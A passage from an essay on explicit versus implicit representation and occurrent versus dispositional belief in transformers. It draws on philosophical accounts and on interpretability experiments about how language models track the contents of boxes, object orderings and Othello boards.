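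A system may store a rule in memory and consult it, or simply execute it. If a chess program's instructions include "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen", the machine will behave as if it believed that it should. Cummins thinks that the programmer believed this but the machine does not. It carries out the instruction much as a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it. Its record of where the pieces stand is different, because the machine can use the record as a premise in reasoning and, if it can learn, test it against evidence. He thinks information must meet these conditions to count as belief or knowledge. Storing the chess program on a disk does not make the instruction a belief, because the software that runs the program reads the disk and the chess-playing system does not.

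The rubber band makes the machine look simpler than it is, since recognising the early part of a game takes some processing. Even so, Cummins's conclusion is hard to avoid. Unlike the machine, someone who believes that the queen should come out early can pass on the advice, wonder whether it is sound and drop it after repeated losses. Schwitzgebel would also have reason to doubt that the machine believes anything about when to move the queen, because his profile for a belief includes drawing further conclusions.

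By Cummins's conditions, the keeping network comes close to believing that the peach is in Box 1, because its table can serve as a premise for an answer and each new sentence can correct it. The rebuilding network's update records come equally close to being beliefs. But the network does not come close to believing anything about the current contents of Box 1, because until the question arrives it has no representation of them to use as a premise and, like the novice with the appliance, still has to compute them.

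### Kirsh on the cost of getting at information

*When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), by the cognitive scientist David Kirsh, begins from the idea that computation makes implicit information explicit. In Kirsh's example, someone who works out the cube root of 125 moves from a description that isn't explicitly about 5 to one that is.

According to Steiner, Kirsh takes printed words as the obvious model of explicit information. Each word has a definite place on the page and a definite meaning, which it keeps when it moves to another sentence, and a reader who knows the language grasps that meaning directly. Kirsh doubts that we should expect representations in the head to have all these properties. He gives most weight to how quickly a system can access and use the information.

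Take a quantity written in three ways:

- 391
- 17 × 23
- 23 + 23 + 23 + …, with seventeen 23s in all

The same number can be written as a numeral, as a product of two two-digit numbers, or as a repeated addition with seventeen terms. The numeral can be read directly. Long multiplication takes four single-digit products and some adding up, and the repeated addition takes sixteen additions. The gap widens as the numbers grow. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes sixteen single-digit products, while the equivalent repeated addition has at least a thousand terms. If explicitness depends on how much computation it takes to get the number, the numeral is the most explicit of the three and the repeated addition the least, with no sharp boundary between them.

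Whether "391" or "17 × 23" is more explicit depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether the number is a multiple of 17 can see the answer in the product but has to divide to get it from the numeral. It also depends on the reader, since someone who remembers that 17 × 23 is 391 can get the numeral from the product with almost no work. So we can call a piece of information more or less explicit only for a particular system, and we have to say which piece of information we mean.

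Kirsh also proposed a stricter test, which requires a system to read a symbol in constant time, meaning within a limit that does not grow with the size of the problem. This would turn the scale back into a yes-or-no distinction, but it seems too strict. Longer sentences take longer to understand, so hardly any English sentence would pass, and even numerals take longer to read when they have more digits. It seems better to keep the scale and use constant time to mark its upper end.

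The table network stores an answer for every possible text, so it can find what Box 1 contains in a single look-up. If explicitness depended only on how little computation retrieval takes, the table network would hold the answer as explicitly as the keeping network does. Steiner reports that the philosopher Andy Clark uses two scales, one for how easily a system can use a piece of information and the other for how many ways it can use it. The table network scores low on the second because each entry answers only one question about one text. The keeping network can consult its own table for a question about any box, and can revise it when the story continues.

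Steiner rejects accounts that count information as explicit if a system can retrieve it easily, partly because they don't distinguish information the system could access from information it is accessing. On these accounts, even unused knowledge stored in a brain's connections can be explicit, whereas Steiner ties explicitness to what is present and occurring. On his definition, a system represents something explicitly at a given time if it contains a distinct physical structure whose occurrence at that time has the function of carrying that content. Two distinct structures may share many of their neurons but not all, because complete overlap would leave no way to assign each structure its own content.

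This definition suits neural networks in one respect, because their activations usually spread each piece of information over many numbers, and each number contributes to many pieces. Steiner's objection to accounts based on retrieval effort is less persuasive. How easily a system could retrieve some information and whether it is using that information now are separate questions. Ruth's belief about Lisbon can be easy to retrieve even when she isn't using it.

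### The box story at three prices

The three ways of writing 391 have a close parallel in the box story. The full table, the update records and the raw text all determine what Box 1 contains.

| What the system holds | Work needed to say what Box 1 contains | Work needed to say which object moved last |
|---|---|---|
| Table of boxes after the last sentence | Read one row | No amount of work is enough |
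| Opening arrangement and three update records | Start with the peach, check three records, add the watch and the apple | Read the last record |
| Raw text | Work out what each sentence means, then do the same | Work out what the last sentence means |

The last column corresponds to asking whether 391 is a multiple of 17. A table of only the current state omits the order of events, so the records make the answers to some questions more explicit than the table does. A system that needs to explain how the boxes reached their current state would do better to keep the records.

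The computation needed when a question arrives also differs from the total computation. Suppose that a story has 12 updates, and that making an update, checking a record and reading a row each take one step. The keeping network makes its 12 updates whether or not a question follows, then answers each question in one step. The rebuilding network takes 13 steps per question, because it reads the opening row and checks 12 records each time. For one question, both networks take 13 steps in total. For five questions, the keeping network takes 17 steps and the rebuilding network takes 65, unless it saves its intermediate results.

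People make the same trade-off when they take notes. Kirsh (2010) argues that diagrams, notes and other external representations change how much effort inferences take and make it easier to compute more explicit encodings. Someone who keeps a written list of the boxes while reading the story does a little work at every sentence and almost none at the end.

### Kind or degree?

Fodor, Dennett, Cummins and Steiner would each distinguish the keeping network from the rebuilding network, because just before the question only the keeping network contains a structure that carries the current contents of Box 1. For them this is a difference in kind, however easily the rebuilding network could compute those contents.

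On Kirsh's and Clark's accounts, the keeping network and the rebuilding network differ in degree, and the size of the difference depends on the story. The rebuilding network has little left to compute after three updates, but a lot after a thousand sentences that move the contents of one box to another. On the core-and-consequences definition, the networks differ in kind because only the keeping network has the answer in its core, but both believe the answer as long as it is easy to derive.

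These accounts disagree about a network that writes out a full table of the current state after every tenth sentence. On all of them, the network holds the current state explicitly after the tenth sentence. If the eleventh sentence changes the state, anyone who draws a sharp line has to say that the network no longer holds it explicitly, while Kirsh can say that the network is one record away from it, since it only has to apply that record to the table. Kirsh's description seems to capture better what the network can do, but the sharp line still matters to someone who wants to read the state directly from the activations, because they no longer contain a table of the current state.

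How hard information is to extract also depends on who is extracting it. A later layer may extract the contents of a box from a pattern of activations in one step, while a researcher looking at the same activations needs a trained probe to interpret them. The same information can therefore be explicit for the network and implicit for the researcher.

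## Where the distinction falls in a transformer: weights, activations and context

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that, roughly speaking, a neural network would encode occurrent propositional attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones in its weights. Propositional attitudes are states such as believing or wanting something to be the case, and dispositional ones are typically inactive but can be activated. His example of a dispositional belief is that Paris is the capital of France, and his example of an occurrent attitude is actively judging that France has won more medals than Australia.

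Chalmers doesn't want his proposal to depend on whether machines have minds, so he extends the notion of an attitude to simpler states. Even a thermostat can then represent the temperature and aim at 70 degrees. In the same relaxed sense, we can ask what the box networks believe.

### Facts from training and facts from the story

The mapping suits the Paris example well. A language model that isn't running has no activations, but its weights would lead it to complete "The capital of France is" correctly if someone ran it. The sleeping woman would likewise give the right answer if someone woke her.

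Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues looked for a learned fact inside a language model. They gave the model the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", and then restored the original activations at different layers to see which ones brought the answer back. Apart from the last layer, certain middle layers mattered most. After researchers adjusted such a layer to make the model answer "Rome", it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the change worked in only one direction, since the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower". The researchers may have changed something closer to a readiness to complete certain prompts than to a belief about the tower.

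*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights out of its definition of belief and defines beliefs as representations that emerge in a model's activations in response to an input. If the prompt claims that according to the BBC the capital of France is New York, representations of Paris and New York both emerge, and the paper treats them as competing beliefs. Amplifying one of them steered the model's final answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. This definition is reasonable for studying what happens during a run. As a general account of belief, it has the defect that Price found in the occurrence analysis, because a model that isn't running would believe nothing about Paris.

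In the box story, the apple's location fits neither half of Chalmers's mapping. It isn't stored in the weights, and in the rebuilding network no activation represents the computed location until answering a question requires it. The contents of Box 1 are an even clearer case.

The mapping also conflates being active with being in the activations. In a transformer, a vector that the network computed forty sentences ago is an activation, but it may have no effect on what the network is doing now. Chalmers's wider framework can accommodate such cases, because his list of the facts from which we might work out a network's attitudes includes its inputs and history as well as its weights and activations.

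### Believing that p or q

Chalmers himself points out another difficulty. A system that believes a proposition p arguably also has a dispositional belief in "p or q" for every q. A network that believes Paris is the capital of France would also believe that Paris is the capital or Lyon is, that Paris is the capital or Box 1 is empty, and so on without end. Chalmers would like to build a log of all of an AI system's attitudes, and no log can be infinite. He suggests restricting it to occurrent attitudes or to the most significant ones, or letting people search for the attitudes they care about.

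But the list is long because Chalmers's definition has another problem. It doesn't specify how much work, or what kind, a network must do to make a dispositional attitude occurrent.

Suppose two networks both answer yes when someone asks whether Paris is the capital of France or Lyon is. The direct network has an entry in its weights for this whole "or" statement and looks it up. The inferring network looks up the fact that Paris is the capital, and a general circuit for "or" does the rest. If every "p or q" counts as a dispositional belief, the two networks have the same belief, yet they would behave differently in other situations:

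- If an experimenter edits the entry for the capital of France in both networks, so that they answer "Marseille", the inferring network will now reject the "or" statement. The direct network will go on accepting it until someone edits its other entry too.
- If damage destroys the circuit for "or", the inferring network will fail on all such statements, while the direct network will still get this one right.
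- If someone asks about a combination that never came up in training, the inferring network can answer and the direct network has nothing to look up.

One repair is to count an attitude as dispositional only if the network can make it occurrent with less than some set amount of computation. Kirsh's idea of measuring explicitness by the computation required would give us a scale, and in a transformer we could count layers. But any particular limit would be chosen for convenience, just as any threshold for "easily" would be in the definition of tacit belief. And once we have described which circuits look up what, and in which order, we may not learn anything more by calling the attitude dispositional.

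Chalmers could reply that the two kinds of description serve different purposes. He accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict a system's behaviour better, but values explanations in terms of attitudes because people can understand them and they give reasons. That seems right, though it doesn't determine which attitudes to attribute.

His own definition suggests a better answer. If a dispositional attitude is one that can be activated, there must be something to activate. The direct network has an entry for the "or" statement, but the inferring network doesn't. In Audi's terms, the inferring network therefore has only a disposition to believe "p or q", like the rebuilding network's disposition to believe the answer about Box 1. Classifying it this way removes the infinite list.

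### Five places where a fact about the story can be

To apply the distinction to the story, we need to know when a particular activation counts as active. The way attention works gives a fairly precise test. For each attention head, every token $j$ supplies two vectors, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The value is the information that the token can pass on, and the key determines which later tokens will receive it. The token that the network is now processing, at position $i$, supplies a query $q_i$. The head computes

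$$a_{i,j} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. If the query matches the key of an earlier token well, $a_{i,j}$ is large and that token's value has a strong effect. If the match is poor, $a_{i,j}$ is close to zero and the value has almost none. So we can call a stored record active at a given token to the extent that heads draw on it there.

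By this test, a fact about the box story can be in any of five places.

| Place | What it contains in the box story | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The rule that a moved object leaves its old box | Neither occurrent nor dispositional belief |
| Raw text | The sentences of the story | Neither |
| Update record at an earlier token | Apple from Box 0 to Box 1 | Occurrent while heads draw on it, otherwise dispositional |
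| Full state at one token | The whole table of boxes | Occurrent while heads draw on it, otherwise dispositional |
| Local answer at the last token | Peach, watch and apple | Occurrent |

Chalmers's mapping would make the rule in the weights a dispositional belief, like the fact about Paris. But the fact about Paris can appear in the activations and influence an answer. The rule affects how the network processes every sentence, but the network may not represent it anywhere, much like the arithmetic in Dennett's calculator. If the rule can't become occurrent, calling it a dispositional belief is misleading.

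Raw text that the network hasn't yet processed is like an unopened letter on someone's desk. The owner may be about to learn what is in it, but she doesn't believe it yet.

An update record at an earlier token is a better candidate for a dispositional belief, although it is an activation. The network computes it once, and it stays available without having any effect until a later token's query matches its key. An experiment by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, illustrates that real models can hold information in this way. They told a model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and while it processed this message they added a pattern that stands for "lightning". The pattern did not make the model write "lightning" earlier in its reply, and it had a strong effect only when the model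 had to name the planted thought.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this use of attention to a theory of human working memory on which the brain can hold an item in temporary changes to its synapses, without sustained firing, and reactivate it in response to a cue. While a transformer processes its last token, the keys and values of earlier tokens are fixed numbers that, like weights, determine how it responds to a query. They differ from weights mainly in that they last for one text. The comparison suggests amending Chalmers's mapping so that dispositional beliefs could be in the weights or in these stored vectors.

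What the update record makes dispositional, though, is only a belief about a move.

A full table at one token holds the whole world state, so a network that has one can have dispositional beliefs about every box. But a transformer never revises the vectors at earlier tokens. If it keeps a table, it has to write a new one after each sentence, and the old ones remain. By the end of the story it holds four tables, three of them out of date. It makes sense to say that the network believes the latest table, because its answers depend on that one, and that the older tables are at most beliefs about how things used to be. If containing a table were enough for believing it, the network would believe both that the jar is in Box 2 and that Box 2 is empty.

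The local answer is the clearest case of an occurrent state in the list, because it exists only after the question names a box and immediately affects the next word.

Several of these places can hold the same fact at once, and the network may use them for different purposes. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied how a language model keeps track of people and their traits. The model represents each person in a "current-entity slot" at that person's own tokens, and copies the information to a separate "prior-entity slot" at the next person's tokens. A linear probe can recover who is tall from either slot, but the model uses only the current-entity slot to answer whether anyone in the story is tall. The prior-entity copies help with other questions, such as who came after Alice or whether two neighbouring people have conflicting traits. So a representation can be ready for use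 in answering one question but unused for another, even when a probe can recover the information needed for both.

### Deleting the cache

When a model writes a long reply, recomputing every earlier token for each new one would waste a lot of work. The software that runs the model therefore stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache. This is enough because, in the attention formula, a new token needs only the keys and values of earlier tokens.

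The cache saves time but contains nothing that the network couldn't compute again. Lin (2026), in *Persistent Computational State*, describes it as an optimisation over rerunning the text and says operators can delete it freely as long as they keep the tokens. A rebuilt cache gives the same output apart from tiny rounding differences, which can occur when a computer adds the same numbers in a different order.

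Suppose a network has just processed the last sentence of the box story when the operator deletes the cache. A minute later, the question about Box 1 arrives. The software runs the network on the whole story again, and the network answers "the peach, the watch and the apple", as it would have with the cache intact. Did the network lose any beliefs between the deletion and the second run?

There is a good case that the belief survived the operator's deletion. Users could not have noticed the deletion, except perhaps by a short delay. On Schwitzgebel's account, a belief is a pattern of dispositions, and this pattern seems to have remained in place, because the system would have given the same answers to the same questions throughout. We might add that the believer is the whole system, including the stored text, just as some philosophers count Otto's notebook as part of his memory.

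A stored-item theorist would say that the belief was the stored item, so the network lost the belief when the operator deleted the item. On this view, the network formed a new belief with the same content when it was asked the question and used the same sentences again. Similarly, someone who forgets a friend's address and looks it up again believes the same thing as before, but she did not believe it in between.

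I think the case for a loss is stronger. After the deletion, the network is in the same condition as an identical network that has the text but has not begun to process it, so if one believes that the apple is in Box 1, the other does too. If the belief survived the deletion, we would therefore have to say that a network has beliefs about every document in its queue, which is as odd as saying that people believe what is in their unopened letters.

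Someone who says that deletion makes no difference would also struggle to distinguish the keeping network from the rebuilding one. Suppose the story has 60 tokens and the network has 40 layers. Rebuilding the cache then takes 2,400 steps, counting one token in one layer as a step. With the cache intact, the network needs only 40 steps to process a final token that queries the contents of Box 1. If a network can have a belief all along despite needing 2,400 steps of recomputation, it can also have one despite needing 40, so the rebuilding network already believed the answer before the question. A defender could reply that the deleted states had existed before, while the answer about Box 1 had not. But it isn't clear why a state that existed a minute ago should affect what the network believes now.

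The cache can also hold something that the text does not determine. If Gurnee and colleagues had deleted the cache after planting "lightning" and rebuilt it from the message's text alone, the planted pattern would have been gone. The deletion would have changed the model's answer, so on any of these theories the network would have lost something.

Some systems lose more than that in normal use. Lin studied world models that generate video of a simulated scene. Their state includes the position of a random number generator, which nobody can recover from the inputs, so deleting the state destroys a particular simulated world that nothing else records. In one test, Lin saved the last image and the generator's state, let the model simulate something else, then restored both and continued. The result was identical to an uninterrupted run, with a similarity score of 1.0. The score fell to 0.983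 when Lin restored only the image, and to 0.941 when Lin restored neither.

### Active is not the same as reportable

Gurnee and colleagues, who studied models made by their employer, Anthropic, found that being occurrent and being reportable do not always go together. The two properties are easy to confuse because people can usually report what they are actively thinking.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for activation patterns that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, now or later. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, a small change to it alters the vectors in the final layer at token $t$ and at every later token $t'$. The matrix of derivatives $\partial h_{\text{final},t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}$ describes this effect. The researchers averaged it over many positions in a thousand texts:

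$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix that turns the model's final vectors into word scores, gives a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, the list shows what the vector would dispose the model to say across many situations, regardless of what it is about to say in this one. The term "J-space" refers to what a small number of these word patterns, usually no more than 25, can express together. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

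They then tested whether the model uses these patterns. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and name it, it answered "Soccer", and the word appeared in the list just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the "Soccer" pattern with the "Rugby" pattern, it answered "Rugby". When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, and after a swap from "spider" to "ant" it answered 6, although the prompt named neither animal. On 50 prompts with such an unspoken intermediate step, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

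The most relevant experiment here involved line length. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with lines of roughly equal width and break its own lines in the right place, so it must keep track of how many characters a line contains. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered "46", or "65" after the same swap. When they asked only for the first letter of the count, it answered "F", or "S" after the swap. The pattern held across eleven passages.

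The character count was therefore active in the relevant sense, because it affected where the lines broke. But it was not in the format the model uses for reports until a question required it. If we defined occurrent states as those ready for report, we would have to say that the model had no occurrent representation of line length even while it was using the count to break lines.

A representation can also be in the reportable format without being used in the current task. When the model continued a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens, but swapping it for "French" had no effect on the continuation, which remained fluent Spanish. The same swap changed the model's answer when it was asked which language the passage was in. It also made the model name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language.

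These results also suggest why a transformer might not keep a running description of a situation. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model doesn't need to carry state forward in its J-space because attention lets it go back to any earlier token. When they gave the model long lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were present in the lens at any one time. Removing the ten strongest J-space patterns at each position, over a wide band of layers, left ordinary text prediction mostly intact but reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. If combining update records resembles two-step reasoning, a model that rebuilds world state may depend on the J-space when it is asked the question, even though it doesn't store the state there beforehand.

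Swaps often fail, and summaries tend to show the successful ones. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language account of the research, a swap from "France" to "China" changes the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. The paper reports that 76 of 192 swaps of this general kind, involving countries, months, animals and numbers, succeeded, and that 101 did when the researchers doubled the strength of the change.

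The lens also gives only a list of single words, so something could be absent from the list because the lens has no word for it. That can't explain why the numbers were absent during line-breaking, since they appeared when the researchers asked for them. The list does not show how the words belong together. Someone who found "apple", "peach", "0" and "1" in it would still not know which box the apple was in.

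## Experiments on when language models compute world state

Like the imaginary box networks, a trained language model might keep the whole table or rebuild one row when a question arrives, but it might also combine the two methods in an unexpected way. Tang and colleagues studied what models of realistic size do. Earlier studies of how such models link objects to places mostly used stories in which nothing moves, so a model could answer a question by finding the one sentence that mentions the box.

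### Four hypotheses about boxes

Tang and colleagues worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-weight model with extra training on code, and repeated the main tests on the larger Llama-3.1-70B. They changed the opening description from "Box 1 contains the apple" to "The apple is in Box 1". With the old wording, a model could complete "Box 1 contains the ..." by finding the same phrase earlier in the text and copying the next word.

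Their first two hypotheses were that the model works like the network that keeps the state or like the one that rebuilds it. If the model computes the state only when asked, it could do so in two ways. Successive layers at the last token might work through the story in order. For Box 1, an early layer would then represent only the peach, a later layer the peach and the watch, and a still later layer all three objects. Or the layers might combine all the relevant sentences in parallel and never represent the box's earlier contents.

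To find out when the model works out the state, Tang and colleagues trained probes on the vector at the final "the" of the question. For each of 100 nouns, a global probe predicted which box the object was in, a local probe predicted whether it was in the queried box, and a mention probe predicted whether the story had named it. Since most of the nouns are missing from any one story, the researchers scored the probes on the objects that the story mentions. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3 at every layer, where guessing among seven boxes and "nowhere" gives about 0.12. The local probes came close to 0.9, where guessing gives 0.5. The mention probes also did well, so the vector held information about which objects the story had named but did not sort them by box. Llama-3.1-70B gave the same pattern.

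The 0.9 accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The full story names nine objects, and three end up in Box 1. A probe that always answered "not in the box" would be right for six of the nine, and for eight if the box in question held one object. An appendix gives more informative figures. At the final "the", the local probes found 63% of the objects in the queried box, and 57% of the objects they placed there belonged there. Tang and colleagues also trained probes at the box numbers inside the operations, such as the "2" in "Remove the jar from Box 2", to test whether the model had already computed that box's new contents. Accuracy there was 88%, almost the same as the 89% at the final "the", but the probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of their placements were correct. This contrast between positions is stronger evidence for on-demand state than the headline accuracy.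 In Llama-3.1-70B, the probes at the box numbers still did poorly, finding 51% of the objects with 15% of placements correct.

The researchers then tested whether the layers work through the story in order. Using stories where the model had answered correctly, they trained probes at the last token to recover what the queried box had held before its most recent changes. If the layers do work in order, these older contents should be readable in earlier layers than the final contents. Neither model consistently showed this pattern, and Tang and colleagues conclude that the models process the changes in parallel.

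### How a model puts an object in a box and takes it out

To explain how the queried box's contents reach the last token, Tang and colleagues traced the attention heads that lead the model to name an object that a "Put" sentence has added to a box. Early in the network, heads at the box number in that sentence pick up the object's position in the order of the story. When the question names the same box, heads at the box number in the question attend to the earlier box number and retrieve that position. Other heads pass it to the final "the", and later heads use it to find the object and copy its name. An intervention showed that the heads pass along a position in the text. When the researchers replaced the middle-layer activations at the last token with those from a second story that had other objects in a different order, the model named the objects in the original story at the second story's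 positions.

Removal is harder to study because the correct answer omits the removed object. Tang and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 700 object-box pairs to classify whether the object had never been in the box, was in it, or had been there until a sentence removed it. The probes succeeded at both the word for the object and the box number, in roughly the fifth to tenth layers. To find out which copy of this signal, which they call a remove tag, mattered, the researchers erased it from the activations at one of the two words. The model named the jar again when they erased the tag at the word "jar", but erasing it at the box number had no effect.

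So the model has the information that the jar left Box 2, but the signal that affects its answer amounts to "the jar was removed". Consistent with this, a sentence that removes an object from a different box still makes the model less likely, relative to the other objects in the story, to name that object for the queried box. The tags also do not accumulate into a list of removals. Probes at one operation did little better than chance when they also had to report removals from earlier sentences. Each sentence leaves a record of its own change, much as in the imaginary rebuilding network, except that the record of a removal omits the box.

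### Three stories that expose the shortcut

The shortcut causes no errors in the standard box task, where every object is unique, because an object removed from its box is no longer in any box. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of story in which the shortcut would give wrong answers, and tested 300 of each. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model left out the object it should have named.

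| Story | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and an instruction removes it from Box 0 | The hat is still in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3, and an instruction removes the one in Box 0 | Box 3 still holds a pill | 56% | 27% |
| An instruction removes the peach from Box 1, and another puts it in Box 0 | Box 0 holds the peach | 62% | 1% |

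The first story is the weakest evidence of the three because its instruction is impossible to follow, and a reader might reasonably assume the writer meant Box 3. The two pills are a cleaner test. A network with an up-to-date table would change the row for Box 0 and leave the row for Box 3 unchanged.

Tang and colleagues then erased the remove tag in the stories that each model had got wrong. In the first two kinds of story, this restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of cases, which supports their explanation of the errors. Erasing the tag worked in only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's failures on the stories with the returning peach. Those stories also require the model to get two operations in the right order, and erasing a tag cannot supply that order. The larger model hardly ever failed on these stories, so it must have some way to let a later "Put" override an earlier "Remove".

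### Limits of the box experiments

The probes were linear, so they would miss a table that the model stored nonlinearly. They also read one token at a time, so they could have missed a description spread thinly over many tokens. Tang and colleagues tried the full stop after the last operation and every word of the question, and got the best results from the final "the".

CodeLlama-13B's poor performance on the task also limits these findings. Even excluding questions about empty boxes, which the prompt's wording gives it no way to answer, it produced a completely correct list in only 2% to 29% of cases, depending on how many operations affected the queried box. After a single operation, it got the first word of the answer right much more often, in 84% of cases for removals and 91% for additions, and many of the experiments used only these correct cases. Llama-3.1-70B got 26% to 56% of full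 lists right with the bare prompt on which the researchers trained their probes, and 57% to 91% when the prompt included two solved examples. A model might use a different method when it does the task well. In CodeLlama-13B, adding solved examples weakened one side effect of removal, which was strongest for the boxes nearest the affected one.

The last limit is that every operation in the stories names the object it affects, so the model can later find what it needs by looking for names. Tang and colleagues suspect that this is why their models show no intermediate states, while networks trained on a task without such names do show them.

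### Reshuffling objects without naming them

In their 2025 work on state tracking, Li and colleagues gave transformers a series of instructions to reorder three or five objects. The instruction 42315, for example, swaps the first and fourth objects and leaves the others where they are. Objects are identified only by their current position, so where an object ends up depends on every earlier instruction that moved it. The researchers trained small models, mostly from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, on sequences of 100 instructions to give the order of the objects after each one.

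They compared four methods that a network might use. It could apply the reshuffles one at a time, one per layer. It could compute the result in a fixed number of layers, which is possible for three objects. Or it could merge neighbouring reshuffles in rounds, as the rebuilding network could merge its updates, so that the vector at token $t$ after layer $l$ represents the combined effect of the last $2^l$ reshuffles:

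$$h_{t,l} = a_{t-2^l+1}\cdots a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the reshuffle at token $t$, and seven layers are enough for all 100 tokens. The fourth method adds a shortcut to the merging. Any reshuffle can be broken down into two-object swaps, and early layers can easily compute whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. That rules out half the possible orders (three of the six for three objects, 60 of the 120 for five), and merging identifies the correct order among those left.

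Li and colleagues found the two merging methods and no sign of the others. The accuracy of probes for the final order rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer, as expected from merging, whereas it would rise at a steady rate if the models applied one reshuffle per layer. They also ran each model on two sequences that differed only in the first reshuffle, and copied activations for the opening stretch of one into the other. In deeper layers, they had to copy a longer stretch to affect the answer, because the information had already moved to later tokens.

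Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, while Pythia models pretrained on ordinary text usually merged without the shortcut. The models without the shortcut were generally more accurate on sequences of new lengths, though all of them lost accuracy sharply beyond roughly the training length. Training a model first to report only odd or even could also push it towards the shortcut.

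At each token, these networks rebuild the complete order of the objects from merged stretches of the sequence instead of revising the order from the previous token. They rebuild it every time because training required the order after every instruction. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

### Othello

In the board game Othello, the state of the board determines which moves are legal. In 2022 and 2023, Kenneth Li, Neel Nanda and their respective colleagues reported that a transformer trained to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves had features in its activations that represented the board. Because the training data contained only moves, many people took this as good evidence that learning to predict a sequence can produce a model of the world behind it.

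*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports that later studies by Vafa and colleagues, in 2024 and 2025, found the network's representation of the board fragile, especially when two different boards allow the same next moves. The title of another 2024 analysis describes the network as a bag of heuristics.

The early Othello result and the box result can both be right. An Othello network has to predict a legal move after every move, and the answer can depend on pieces all over the board, so the board state matters at every token. In a box story, the contents of Box 5 rarely affect the next word until someone asks about Box 5. If a network represents something its next prediction doesn't need, the explanation would have to come from its training.

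### Computing something early for later use

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a transformer's activations at an early token might help with a later prediction. In pre-caching, the network computes something irrelevant to the next token because it will be useful later. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the network computes only what the next token requires, and this happens to help later too.

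The two can be separated because they depend on different parts of the training signal. Let $\ell_j$ be the error in the prediction at token $j$, and let $\theta_i$ stand for the weights as the network uses them at token $i$. (They are the same weights at every token, but it helps to count their effects separately.) Training adjusts the weights according to

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i}\;\sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

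The terms with $j = i$ reward computation that helps the current prediction, and the terms with $j > i$ reward computation at one token that helps at a later one. Wu and colleagues trained some networks without the second kind of term, which they call myopic training. A myopic network can still use information computed at earlier tokens, but its training doesn't reward computing that information for later use.

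The first experiment used a task that practically requires a network to compute in advance. The network received a series of random numbers and sometimes had to output the sum of a sine function of the last ten. This is manageable if it computes each sine as the number arrives, but very hard if it has to compute all ten at once. When the sum was required at every position, ordinary training reached an error of 0.0074, while myopic training reached 1.26, no better than always answering zero.

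On ordinary text, a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights had an error of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier tokens had an error of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept most of the benefit of earlier tokens without any incentive to prepare for later ones. In the Pythia family, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion weights. That comparison is less controlled, because the Pythia models had already gone through ordinary training before myopic training.

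An update record in a box story could well be a breadcrumb, since a model has to work out what "Put the watch into Box 1" is about in order to predict how the sentence continues. A running table of seven boxes would mostly be pre-caching, because hardly any next word depends on all seven. If small models do little pre-caching, it isn't surprising that they keep no table. The Pythia trend gives some reason to expect more pre-caching in larger models, but Tang and colleagues found no table in Llama-3.1-70B, which is 25 times the size of the largest model in Wu's comparison.

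Rofin and colleagues add a third source of apparently useless features, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a network that learns a computation useful at some positions will also perform it at others. They trained a new network on random Othello games and compared squares that affect which moves are legal next with squares that do not. As they had predicted, linear probes recovered the irrelevant squares less well. They then estimated how much each part of the training signal had contributed to representing the squares. For irrelevant squares, the contribution of the immediate next move was indistinguishable from zero. Circuit sharing contributed most, and pre-caching contributed a smaller amount. This explains why the network's board representation is poor at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves, since those boards differ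 only in squares that the network doesn't need to represent to predict the next move.

### Looking back from the question

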